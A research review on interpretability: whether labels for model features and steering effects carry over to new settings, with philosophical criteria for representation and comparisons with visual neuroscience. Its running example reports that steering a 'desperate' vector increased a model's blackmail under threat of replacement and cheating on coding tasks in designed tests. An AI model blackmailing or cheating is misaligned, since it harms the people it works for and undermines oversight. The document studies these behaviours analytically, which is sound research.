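Transportability is the study, within causal inference, of when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. The developer can correct the figure if the effect on each type of request is the same in use as in the test and the developer knows the mix of requests in use. If *q*ₖ is the share of type *k* in use and *e*ₖ is the effect on it, the average effect in use is Σₖ *q*ₖ*e*ₖ, which gives the 4 points in the last row.

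Reweighting can correct only for recorded differences, so it fails when users bring a type of task that nobody tested. Suppose real use is 10 per cent direct requests, 60 per cent role-play and 30 per cent long tasks with tools, and the long tasks were not tested. The average effect is then 4 + 0.3*e* points, where *e* is the unknown effect on long tasks. If *e* could be anything from −20 to +40, the average lies between −2 and +16, so the developer can't be sure that steering helps. The effect may also vary within the tested types, for instance between languages if all the direct requests tested were in English.

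The average also doesn't show how individual prompts change. A 40-point rise in the refusal rate could mean that 40 prompts in 100 switch from an answer to a refusal, or that 55 switch to a refusal while 15 switch from a refusal to an answer. A safety team would want to know about the second case.

Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which the effects of interventions did not carry over, such as edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when somebody paraphrased the prompt. Ablating heads in the small transformers that classified strings of brackets also suggested that an intervention's effects may not carry over.

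### Attention heads that passed three tests and failed a fourth

A researcher might hope that several kinds of evidence together would be enough, even if each is weak by itself. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined this in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for simple operations on numbers, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke tested attention heads for four properties:

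- Necessity: setting the head's output to zero makes the correct answer much less probable, and does so more for one kind of task than for others.
- Decodability: a simple probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
- Same-prompt repair: after the head has been removed, putting its original activation back on the same prompt undoes most of the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: copying the activation from, say, an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt makes the model add.

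When Quirke removed five attention heads from Qwen, the probability of the correct answer to clock-time problems fell to about 15 per cent of its former value (a drop of 1.875 in log-probability). On other tasks it fell to no less than about 62 per cent (a drop of at most 0.486). The leading head had most of its effect while the model processed the prompt. Restoring its activation at that stage repaired 82 per cent of the damage, compared with 6 per cent when it was restored during the answer. The heads also contained readable information about the task. A natural label for the leading head would be that it signals whether to add or subtract.

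Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as probable. In a control, the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the log-probability rose even more, by 1.338. The activation must therefore have carried something general about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

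The pattern held more widely. Eight other heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, had most of their effect on the prompt, and went through the transfer test, which all eight failed. In five, the copied activation had almost no effect or an effect in the wrong direction, and in three, a control did about as well. The eight come from only five combinations of model and task, so they are not eight independent results.

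The evidence for decodability is also less specific than it sounds, because the probes' accuracies of 0.76 to 0.93 are for telling one family of tasks from another. A probe on a head can detect that a prompt is about clock times but not whether to add or subtract. Some individual heads did allow finer distinctions. For example, a probe on one Llama head identified the type of question about digits with an accuracy of 0.92.

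The head may still help choose the operation even though the transfer failed, because the target prompt still told the model to subtract and all the other heads were still processing that instruction. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transfer. A vector made from examples of a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Overriding did work in a tiny transformer built for the purpose, but only one of three training runs formed the kind of internal state the test needed. Quirke therefore concludes only that the four kinds of evidence are separable, not that these models lack a portable instruction. Quirke ran the full test on about half of the possible combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts for each kind of task.

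The source and target prompts shared a template and answer format. If the effect of a head's activation cannot be predicted across such a small change, a label such as "selects addition" is too strong. Concept vectors pass a looser version of this test when a vector derived from one kind of text changes behaviour in another, as the "desperate" vector derived from stories did in programming tasks. A stricter version, suggested by Quirke's controls, would compare that vector with one derived from stories that have the same debts and deadlines but no despair.

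### Activations that no prompt would produce

An intervention can also change behaviour by putting the model into a state it never reaches by itself. On real text, a model's activations seem to stay within a small part of activation space, and researchers call this part the activation manifold. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a ring. An intervention that moves an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes it off the ring and through the empty middle. The later layers weren't trained on activations there, so their response may have little to do with how the model normally handles days.

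*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered activations that represent distributions of numbers with means between 300 and 700. Steering in a straight line from one mean to another produced predictions far from any distribution of the intended kind, while steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations kept the predictions much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the same idea, moving through coordinates of the manifold of natural activations so that every intermediate activation stays on it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its theory, but does not measure, that stronger steering moves activations further from the manifold and makes the output less reliable.

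How strongly researchers steer a feature affects what they can conclude from the result. If a feature's activity never exceeds 12 on ordinary text, an effect that appears only when they set it to 60 is weak evidence about what the feature does there. The effect may still be useful for controlling the model.

Researchers can check in two ways whether general disruption explains a change in behaviour. The first is to add a random direction of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this in experiments that push a model from one language towards another. If the random direction has no effect, general disruption is not the explanation. This is a lenient control because a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular direction that the model uses. The second way, steering towards an unrelated concept at the same strength, would be a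 harder test.

The other check is to measure how far the intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, after steering and two other interventions on Gemma 3, activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. The paper describes both figures as well within the natural range. That is right for length, but there is some doubt about direction, because 95 per cent of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997. A comparison between two neighbouring token positions is more convincing, because the interventions moved the activations about equally far at both, but their effect on the model's stated confidence was specific to one of them.

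Even an intervention of ordinary size can mislead. Quirke cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour in the expected direction through a normally dormant pathway. The model had not been using that pathway to produce the behaviour.

### The AxBench dispute

If a label reliably predicted the effect of steering, it would be useful whatever the mechanism. Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 to compare methods of steering by their results. A model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while some method pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. Another language model rates the response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

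3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A fine poem without baseball therefore scores 0, and so does a page that repeats the word "baseball". SAE features did worse than a set of simple baselines, and simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the comparison did not do SAEs justice, because it relied on poor labels and used one steering strength for every feature. They made new labels for features of Gemma 2 9B from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions:

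1. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active.
2. They looked for the tag whose posts this share picked out best, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
3. They discarded rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.
4. For each remaining feature, they chose its own steering strength, from 100 to 575.

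On several forums, these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a baseline that trains a small set of extra weights. They did not match prompting, so "near parity" refers only to LoRA.

The result is good evidence that some labels carry over. The tags came from forum posts, but they correctly predicted what steering would do to answers to unrelated instructions. Without the selection by effect on the output, performance fell only modestly, so most of the success came from choosing features that detected the tag well. This is compatible with Arad and colleagues' finding that few features are good at both detection and steering, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 pairs per forum from about 131,000 features.

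Jørgensen and Hansen's reply to Wu and colleagues' benchmark showed that steering can work well for carefully selected features, but this result does not extend to the labels people find in a public directory. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using the existing labels from Neuronpedia, their results were roughly as poor as those Wu and colleagues had reported. Prompting also improved with the reply's new labels, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than a typical automatic description.

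The two sides of the debate also disagree about what successful steering proves. Jørgensen and Hansen think it can confirm a label as the "ground truth" for a feature, because an effect on the output cannot be an accident of the dataset used to write the label. Joshi and colleagues would call such a feature a control handle, meaning a way to push the model towards a concept. To show that the model itself uses the feature to represent the concept, researchers would also need evidence that the effect transfers to other kinds of text and leaves other concepts alone. This narrower reading fits the evidence better. For example, Arad and colleagues' hair feature could steer the model towards hair but was no use for detecting that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

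### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers doubt that they need a causal theory. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for the real goal, and wants researchers to design new methods only after simple ones such as prompting and probing have failed. In a talk on the change, Nanda presented it as a way to work on safety problems in today's models with results that anyone can test. On this view, a feature that helps catch deception in a good set of trials is worth using, and whether "deception" is its correct name matters much less. A decomposition that helps with nothing has little value, even if it is elegant.

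Joshi and colleagues reply that this approach relies on the kind of assumption it was meant to avoid. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if whatever produced the success is also present there. For example, probes built on SAE features did well on familiar data but failed under distribution shift, because the training data had not settled which features should generalise. Several explanations fit the familiar data equally well, forming what they call an equivalence class, and some of those explanations were false elsewhere. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, supports the pragmatic approach overall but raises a similar problem. Google DeepMind's team warns about measures that stop being useful once people optimise for them, but does not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal.

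A pragmatist can answer that causal theory does not supply the missing facts either. In the invented refusal example, using the formula requires knowing the effect of steering on long tasks, which only an experiment on long tasks can measure. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly establishes reliability, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures.

In practice the approaches can be similar. Testing a probe on several kinds of prompt and reporting the errors separately for each provides much of what the transport formula requires. Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini did this. Joshi and colleagues cite it as one of two examples of careful wording, because it describes how well the probes perform and makes no claim about what the model represents.

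The disagreement matters most for inputs that nobody can try beforehand, such as a situation where a model would deceive only after its release. Neither a record of success on proxy tasks nor a causal analysis gives an error rate for that situation. But a causal analysis can identify the assumption a developer is relying on, for example that suppressing a feature works in long tasks as it does in short ones. The developer can then look for cases that come as close as possible to breaking that assumption.

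## What must be shown before a feature may be called a concept?

If steering a model with a feature works, a developer doesn't need to know what the feature represents. But calling the feature "desperate" makes a claim about what its activity means, and people who read the name will expect it to fit conversations that nobody has tested. Philosophers have long debated what justifies such claims about brains. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned their ideas into three conditions that researchers can test on a neural network.

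### Vehicle and content

The printed word "fire" is a patch of ink that refers to fire. Philosophers call whatever carries a meaning, such as the ink, the vehicle, and they call what it is about, such as fire, the content. A forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, introduces the distinction to interpretability researchers with the example of an image classifier that separates animals from objects. We are asking about content when we ask which properties of a picture the classifier looks for, such as fur or feathers, and about vehicles when we ask where in the network it processes them.

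A feature is a vehicle, something that carries content, and its label is a claim about what that content is. Several vehicles can have the same content, as some of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" may. One vehicle can also carry several contents. In an example from Harding, BERT must choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". The same activations might carry both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. A researcher trying to remove only the number might also damage the structure, and then wrongly conclude that BERT relies on the number.

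A single activation has no content by itself. A reading of 7 along the "desperate" vector is informative only when compared with the readings for other texts. Harding therefore treats the whole pattern of activations over a set of inputs as the vehicle of representation, so what the activations mean depends partly on which inputs are in the set.

### Harding's three conditions

A pattern of activations represents a property, according to Harding, if it meets these conditions:

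- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She intends them as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers disagree about the details. These building blocks have much in common with the philosopher Shea's account, in which internal states have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in processes that serve some task.

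Information is the easiest condition to test. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. This is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe that predicts *Z* well on inputs held back from its training shows that the amount is at least a certain size.

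The condition is easy to meet. Barenholtz found that averaged static word vectors, which involve no language model, explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places. They also separated sentences about pain from matched control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Probes on Llama-2 explained much more of the variation in coordinates (88 to 91 per cent), mostly because they put more places in the right country. Within a country, every method ordered places poorly. A successful probe therefore does not prove that the model has an internal map.

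To test whether a model uses information about *Z*, researchers have to make that information harder to read from the activations while leaving information about other properties intact. Harding requires that every plausible probe for *Z* becomes less certain, and that probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent after a singular subject and "are" 1 per cent. If the activations carried the subject's number, removing it should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent, the output would also be worse, but this would not be evidence about singular and plural.

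Showing that a model misrepresents something requires a case where the model makes an error. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes only the activation, until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

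The third condition adds the possibility of error, which information alone may not supply. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke that appears without fire does not misrepresent anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Dretske defined carrying information so strictly that a state can carry only true information. If representing were just carrying information in that sense, no state could misrepresent anything.

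No experiment can control for every other property or try every possible probe. Harding accepts this and treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approach more or less closely, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

### A verdict for one task

Each of the three conditions refers to a task, which Harding defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. The same feature in the same model can therefore meet the conditions on one set of inputs and fail them on another.

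Suppose a feature labelled "desperate" is either on or off. In a test with 500 desperate stories and 500 calm ones, it is on for every desperate story and off for every calm one. It removes an observer's one bit of uncertainty about whether a story is desperate, so it carries one bit of information. Suppose the model then runs 1,000 coding sessions, half of which fit the label. The feature is on in all 500 of those, but also in 250 others where the model is only rushing. It is therefore on in three-quarters of the sessions, and the label fits two-thirds of those. The label never fits when the feature is off, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits, and the feature carries only about 0.31 bits.

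The verdict from the stories was correct, but it covered only stories. Harding requires a probe to succeed on new inputs, but those inputs come from the same task. Open-ended use has no fixed set of inputs and often no agreed measure of a good output, so researchers can't use her conditions to reach a single verdict on it. They would have to divide it into tasks they can describe, such as long coding sessions or conversations in Serbian, and test each one.

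Harding describes two ways an incorrect representation can arise. Something may go wrong in the layers that produce the activation, or those layers may work normally while the inputs have changed. Some philosophers deny that the second kind is misrepresentation. Their objection matters here because open-ended use mostly produces cases of the second kind, in which the network does what training made it do, but on text unlike its training or test data.

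### Would a map of Toronto count?

Harding's reliance on tasks is too restrictive for Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how the owner gets from any other point in the city to any other. If someone could only say that the map represents Toronto for the first journey, the claim would explain much less. Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that mention no particular task. An internal state represents something if

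- it carries information about that thing,
- the system can exploit the information,
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. At its best it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. Researchers then retrained it on games with a quarter of the possible lines of play removed, and it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. A stored list of positions and replies could hardly explain this, because the model had never seen many of the positions. Yetman concludes that it must have learned something more general.

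Yetman is right that people want general claims, but those claims still need evidence. Someone who monitors a model for desperation needs the label to work on future conversations, and a label restricted to the original stories would be useless to them. A person who has made one journey with a map has some reason to trust it elsewhere, because maps usually come from a survey of the whole city. Researchers have no such background knowledge about most features. Some answerability features, for example, looked reliable on SQuAD but failed on other questions.

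The two views are compatible if Yetman's conditions define what a label means and Harding's define what a particular experiment has shown. Results on several different tasks can then each support the general claim that the label is correct. Even Yetman's notion of robustness covers only minor changes in circumstances, and going from a paragraph of fiction to half a million tokens of code is a large change. The Othello test is also less demanding than open-ended use, because the rules and the notation stayed the same.

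Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation condition. Harding thinks correct representations should help explain a model's successes and incorrect ones its failures. But a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways. Because a map's correctness doesn't determine whether its user succeeds, Yetman concludes that a list of conditions need not include misrepresentation.

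The examples do show that correctness and success don't always go together. However, Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the second example depends on that possibility, because its map misrepresents the side streets. The objection is a bigger problem for her test. Correcting the side streets would not help a driver who stays on the highways, so the test would miss the error. It would reveal the error only on a task where side streets matter.

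Yetman adds that knowledge can't be false, although it presumably represents something. This objection seems less serious, since a belief that counts as knowledge could have been false if the facts had been different. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It treats Harding's third condition, that a representation can be wrong, as redundant for its purposes. Omitting the condition makes little difference there, because a belief that can be more or less accurate can also be wrong. The condition is worth keeping for feature labels, because if nothing would count as the feature being wrong, people can stretch the label to cover whatever activates it.

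### Three levels of representation

Some of the disagreement arises because fields mean different things by "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these meanings into three levels.

| Level | What makes an internal state a representation | When it misrepresents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something | Never |
| 2. Usable | Its information is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that the system could use | When it fails an assumed task or decoder |
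| 3. Used | It affects later processing or behaviour | When it causes a particular mistake |

A probe normally provides evidence at Level 2, because researchers choose a property they think matters and a simple classifier that stands in for the rest of the network. Steering and ablation provide evidence at Level 3. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. An engineer who wants to build a detector can stop at Level 2, because the detector works whether or not the model uses the information. A developer who wants to prevent blackmail by suppressing a vector needs evidence at Level 3.

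None of the levels requires a representation to work in new conditions. Baker and colleagues come closest when they discuss invariance as one way for a format to be usable. A state that means "there is a cat" is more useful if it occurs whether the cat is seen from the front, seen from the side or heard. On their account, a state that occurs only for cats seen from the front would be less usable but could still be a representation. A causal test on one set of prompts can therefore put a feature at Level 3 without showing that its label will hold on other text.

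### Which principles concern new conditions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives invariance a more central place. Drawing on the history of neuroscience, it begins with a warning about measurement and adds five principles. The table restates each as a question about a labelled feature.

| Principle | Question about the feature | Bearing on new conditions |
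|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Would another method give a different answer? | Indirect: a layer or threshold that suits the test may not suit other text |
| Explanatory object | Is a single direction the right thing to study? | Indirect: a group of features may be more stable than any one of them |
| Use | Does later computation depend on the information? | None by itself |
| Causal role | What operation does the feature perform? | Indirect: a known operation gives predictions for new inputs |
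| Organisation | How do the components depend on one another? | Indirect: other components may change the feature's effect |
| Invariance | What stays the same when conditions change? | Direct |

Causal role is a stricter requirement than use. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues conclude that the measured effect reflects the rest of the model as well as the head. They recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do and predicting which quantities should change and which should not.

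Under the invariance principle, researchers who have found an explanation should repeat their analysis under different conditions to see which parts still hold. In work that Hu and colleagues cite, the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, although the components implementing it changed. Individual SAE features also varied between training runs, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A label may therefore be more reliable for a subspace than for a single feature.

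Much of this evidence comes from comparing different models or SAEs, but in open-ended use the model usually stays the same and the text changes. A feature that reappears in ten training runs could still respond to the wrong things in all ten, so it must also be tested on different text.

### The "desperate" vector, condition by condition

The published evidence on the "desperate" vector meets few of these conditions fully, and hardly any of it comes from open-ended use. In the table, "tests" includes Anthropic's evaluation scenarios, even those that look realistic.

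| Condition | In tests | In open-ended use |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Met | Partly met |
| Use | Partly met | Untested |
| Misrepresentation | Untested | Untested |
| Robust behaviour (Yetman) | Partly met | Untested |
| Measurement | Partly met | Untested |
| Explanatory object | Partly met | Untested |
| Causal role | Partly met | Untested |
| Organisation | Untested | Untested |
| Invariance | Partly met | Untested |

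**Information.** Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors were generally most active in the parts of a story where a character's emotion became apparent. In real chat logs, the passages that activated the vectors most strongly also fitted the labels, but the model was only reading those conversations, not taking part in them, so the table gives partial credit for open-ended use.

Steering the model towards "desperate" increased blackmail and cheating, so the vector can affect both. Harding's test for use also requires that other information stay intact, and the results don't show that steering left information about urgency, danger or shortage of money unchanged. If steering changed any of these, that change could have caused the increase. Yetman requires that the system can exploit the information and that the state plays a causal part, and both requirements depend on the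 same evidence.

An experiment on the model's preferences also supports the use condition for emotion vectors in general. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair and used the choices to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. They then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activation and preference before steering predicted the effect of steering very well (a correlation of 0.85).

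In that rare case, readings from a set of vectors predicted what would happen when researchers changed the vectors. In Harding's terms, this is strong evidence for one task, in which the model chooses between two short descriptions. It doesn't show whether the same vectors influence the model's choices four hours into a piece of work.

**Robust behaviour and invariance**

The vector still influenced the model when the setting changed from fiction to blackmail and programming, but only in scenarios that researchers had designed to tempt the model.

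The main findings held when Sofroniew and colleagues skipped the step that removes directions found in neutral text, but they do depend on where in the text one takes the measurement. The study left open how much of the blackmail and cheating is due to other representations.

The vector may help determine how a reply develops, since its activity just before the reply predicts its activity during it, but how it affects the reply is unclear. It might make rule-breaking more attractive, make honest options seem hopeless or shorten the search for alternatives. All three would increase cheating, but they predict different behaviour on a task where cheating is impossible. Researchers would also need to know how the vector interacts with others, such as "calm", before they could describe how the vectors are organised.

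### Who is mistaken when the vector responds to a token budget?

If the vector represents "somebody here is desperate", the model may have made an error when the vector responded to the token budget in the long coding session, because no person there was desperate. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar case in people, who often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds both to faces and to outlets that look like them, we could say either that it represents faces and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "faces or face-like objects" and is always right. The information the area carries is consistent with both descriptions, so Baker and colleagues choose between them by asking what the area is for. If its function is to identify other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake.

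Alternatively, the model was right and the label is wrong, because the vector's content is "something is running out".

The model may also have a concept wider than the English word "desperation", such as "few ways are left to reach a goal that matters". Human desperation would be one example, and a long task with a shrinking budget could be another. Such a concept could have applied to people at first and gained a new use during training. Baker and colleagues point out that a representation can take on a new role without any error, as when people use positions along a line to stand for dates.

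The readings of invented texts would help to separate these possibilities. An entry of "active" means that the hypothesis predicts a high reading.

| Text | Somebody is desperate | Something is running out | Few ways left to reach an important goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log shows a program on its last permitted attempt to save a hospital's records | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The model has almost no tokens left, but the remaining tasks are optional | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
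| A rich and healthy parent has tried every treatment for a sick child | Active | Inactive | Active |

Suppose the vector is active on the first and third texts and inactive on the second. That pattern fits both the wider concept and a concept of human desperation that the model applies to the program by mistake. Readings alone aren't enough to distinguish a wide concept from a narrow one that the model sometimes misapplies.

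Harding's test for misrepresentation could help here. Researchers would lower the vector's activity on the log, keep other information as constant as they can, and ask the model what should happen next. If its advice improves, for example by no longer recommending a reckless repair, the activity was probably an error. If the advice gets worse because the model overlooks how serious the situation is, the activity was useful and the wider description fits better. If nothing changes, the model wasn't using the vector on that text.

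The result depends on what counts as better advice. Steering away from "desperate" in the blackmail scenario eliminated the blackmail, which most people would call an improvement. This doesn't show that the vector had misrepresented anything, because the assistant in that story did face replacement and had few options, and an accurate representation of a bad situation can lead to bad behaviour. Harding therefore requires the output to improve in a way that fits the property, but in open-ended use people may disagree about what that would be.

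Sofroniew and colleagues describe a vector as active when an emotion is relevant to the text, which is a looser standard than any in the three columns. By that standard, the vector's activation in the coding session was not an error, provided that desperation helped to predict what a writer in that position would do next. The description fits their evidence well, but desperation can be relevant to almost any text in some way. Unless researchers say in advance which texts should leave the vector inactive, it is hard to see what could prove the label wrong.

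### New words or old ones?

If a model's concept is wider than any human word, a researcher could give it a new name. The argument for doing so assumes that machines and people have different concepts. If they do, existing words bias every description towards the nearest human idea, and readers fill in the rest from their own experience. A new word could refer to whatever the model's concept covers. Harding also expects some properties in these networks to be "alien", meaning that they don't reduce at first glance to concepts people already have.

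A more modest proposal is to rename some emotion vectors by function. "Desperate" might become a term for pursuing a goal under tight constraints, and "calm" might become "inhibitor". The emotion words would still apply when the model is writing about people. One argument for the change is that desperation often disrupts people's thinking, whereas Claude's written reasoning stayed composed when steering made it cheat.

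But a functional name implies more than the human word does. "Inhibitor" implies that the vector holds other activity back, but steering towards "calm" could have reduced blackmail and cheating in several ways. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the result is evidence of causal relevance, while the name implies a causal role. The new name would also be based on the same few tests as the old one, so there is no reason to expect it to hold up better elsewhere. Using different names for one vector in different contexts is also a problem, because somebody has to decide which context applies before knowing what the vector means.

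Human words let anyone predict what a model will do before seeing the data, whereas a newly invented word would first need a definition. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its training includes predicting what a desperate character will do next. The word "desperate" therefore gives us reason to expect, for instance, that a desperate agent is more likely to cheat or threaten. Sofroniew and colleagues tested such expectations, and several came true. Others failed, as when steering strongly towards "angry" reduced blackmail.

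A new word for a feature is hard to define usefully. People must be able to apply the definition to a text without looking at the activations, as they could with "few ways are left to reach a goal that matters". Defining the word as "whatever activates this vector" would guarantee precision and recall of 100 per cent, but an observer would learn nothing from it about the next conversation. A usable description is also a label, so researchers have to check it on text from the intended use, just as they would check "desperate". Until they have done so, it is more cautious to keep the familiar word and state where it has been shown to work, as in "desperate, in short stories and in two kinds of designed test".

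## Does the comparison with brains help, and where does it fail?

A label such as "desperate, in short stories and in two kinds of designed test" includes the settings where somebody has checked it. Neuroscientists have had to add similar limits to their labels for brain cells. From the 1950s onward, they described cells in the visual system by the simple patterns that made them fire. Later, several laboratories recorded from such cells while animals watched natural scenes and found the descriptions only partly right.

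### Bars, gratings and natural scenes

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Researchers mapped its cells with spots, bars and gratings (striped patterns), and found that many cells prefer edges at a particular angle. They summarised each cell by its receptive field, which gives a weight to every point in the image:

*r* = *f*(Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

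Here *s*ᵢ is the brightness at point *i*, *k*ᵢ is the weight on that point, and *f* turns the sum into a firing rate, which cannot fall below zero. The sum has the same form as a linear probe, but a receptive field predicts the cell's activity from the input, while a probe uses the network's activity to predict a property of the input.

Such a model can do very well in a test. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes a model of a cell in a guinea pig's retina, fitted to the cell's response to 100 seconds of randomly flickering light. The model explained 81 per cent of the variation in the cell's response to new flicker, but the new flicker had the same average brightness and contrast as the old. At higher contrast, a cell of this kind becomes less sensitive and sums light over a shorter time, so the old weights no longer fit. In a natural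 film, the contrast keeps changing. The answerability probe similarly did well on new questions from SQuAD but badly on questions about celebrities.

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, compared artificial and natural stimuli directly in awake macaque monkeys. They used three kinds of stimulus:

- films that imitated what a cell receives while the animal looks around a still, black-and-white natural scene
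- rapid sequences of random gratings
- rapid sequences of natural images, which had the spatial structure of the films but not their timing.

Researchers fitted a separate model to each cell's responses to each kind of stimulus. Carandini and colleagues report that each model predicted responses to the kind of stimulus it was fitted to better than responses to the others. The angles and stripe widths that excited a cell stayed about the same whether the images were natural or not, but what inhibited the cell changed in complex ways. Natural timing had a larger effect and altered how the cells responded over time.

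A label such as "prefers vertical edges" could therefore still hold in natural scenes, even though predictions of when and how strongly the cell would fire got worse. In the terms used for features, the detection claim transferred better than the prediction claim.

David and colleagues' model explained about 20 per cent of the variation in V1 responses to the films. Some of the rest was noise, because a neuron never responds exactly the same way twice, so researchers also report the share of the non-noise variation that a model explains. If half of all variation were noise, a model that explained 20 per cent of the total would explain 40 per cent of what any model could. In a follow-up study, a related model by David and Gallant explained about 40 per cent by this measure. In V4, a later visual area, a similar model explained only about 10 per cent, although that figure comes from unpublished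 work and the model left out timing.

Other results at least partly support the old labels. In cat V1, researchers mapped cells using natural images and then predicted the grating angle each cell would prefer, with an average error of only 3.6 degrees. *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas* reports how strongly various properties of video influenced 963 V1 neurons. The group of properties that includes the textbook ones, angle and stripe width, had the largest weight in 449 of them, or 47 per cent.

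Sharpee and Victor (2008) go further in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, writing that receptive fields found with simple stimuli typically do not predict responses to complex ones. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* similarly states that individual V1 neurons' tuning to natural images goes far beyond what gratings suggest. Both statements are compatible with the more favorable results, because a cell can keep its preferred angle and still respond to many other things in a real scene.

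Even where a cell's preferred angle holds, it doesn't settle what the cell represents. Baker and colleagues note that a V1 cell responding to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture. Its response correlates with all three. Tests with gratings can't distinguish these possibilities, because a grating contains no objects.

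### How much of V1 was unexplained?

In 2004 and 2005, Olshausen and Field tried to put a number on what neuroscientists did not know about V1. Their answer was about 85 per cent. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, sets out the calculation:

1. Electrodes miss perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of neurons because their electrical signals are small, another 5 to 10 per cent because they do not respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60 per cent because they rarely fire.
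2. Some neurons belong to more than one of these groups, so a generous estimate is that researchers have adequately sampled 40 per cent of the population.
3. For the sampled neurons, the models explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in responses to natural scenes.

The share explained is therefore between 0.4 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.4, or 12 to 16 per cent.

The estimate is best read as a rough measure of how much remains unexplained, because it depends heavily on how one counts the neurons that nobody has recorded. Olshausen and Field count them all as unexplained. If the unrecorded neurons behaved like the recorded ones, the share explained would rise to 30 or 40 per cent, which is still modest. The estimate also treats predicting a response as the same as understanding it, although a model can predict a response without helping us understand it.

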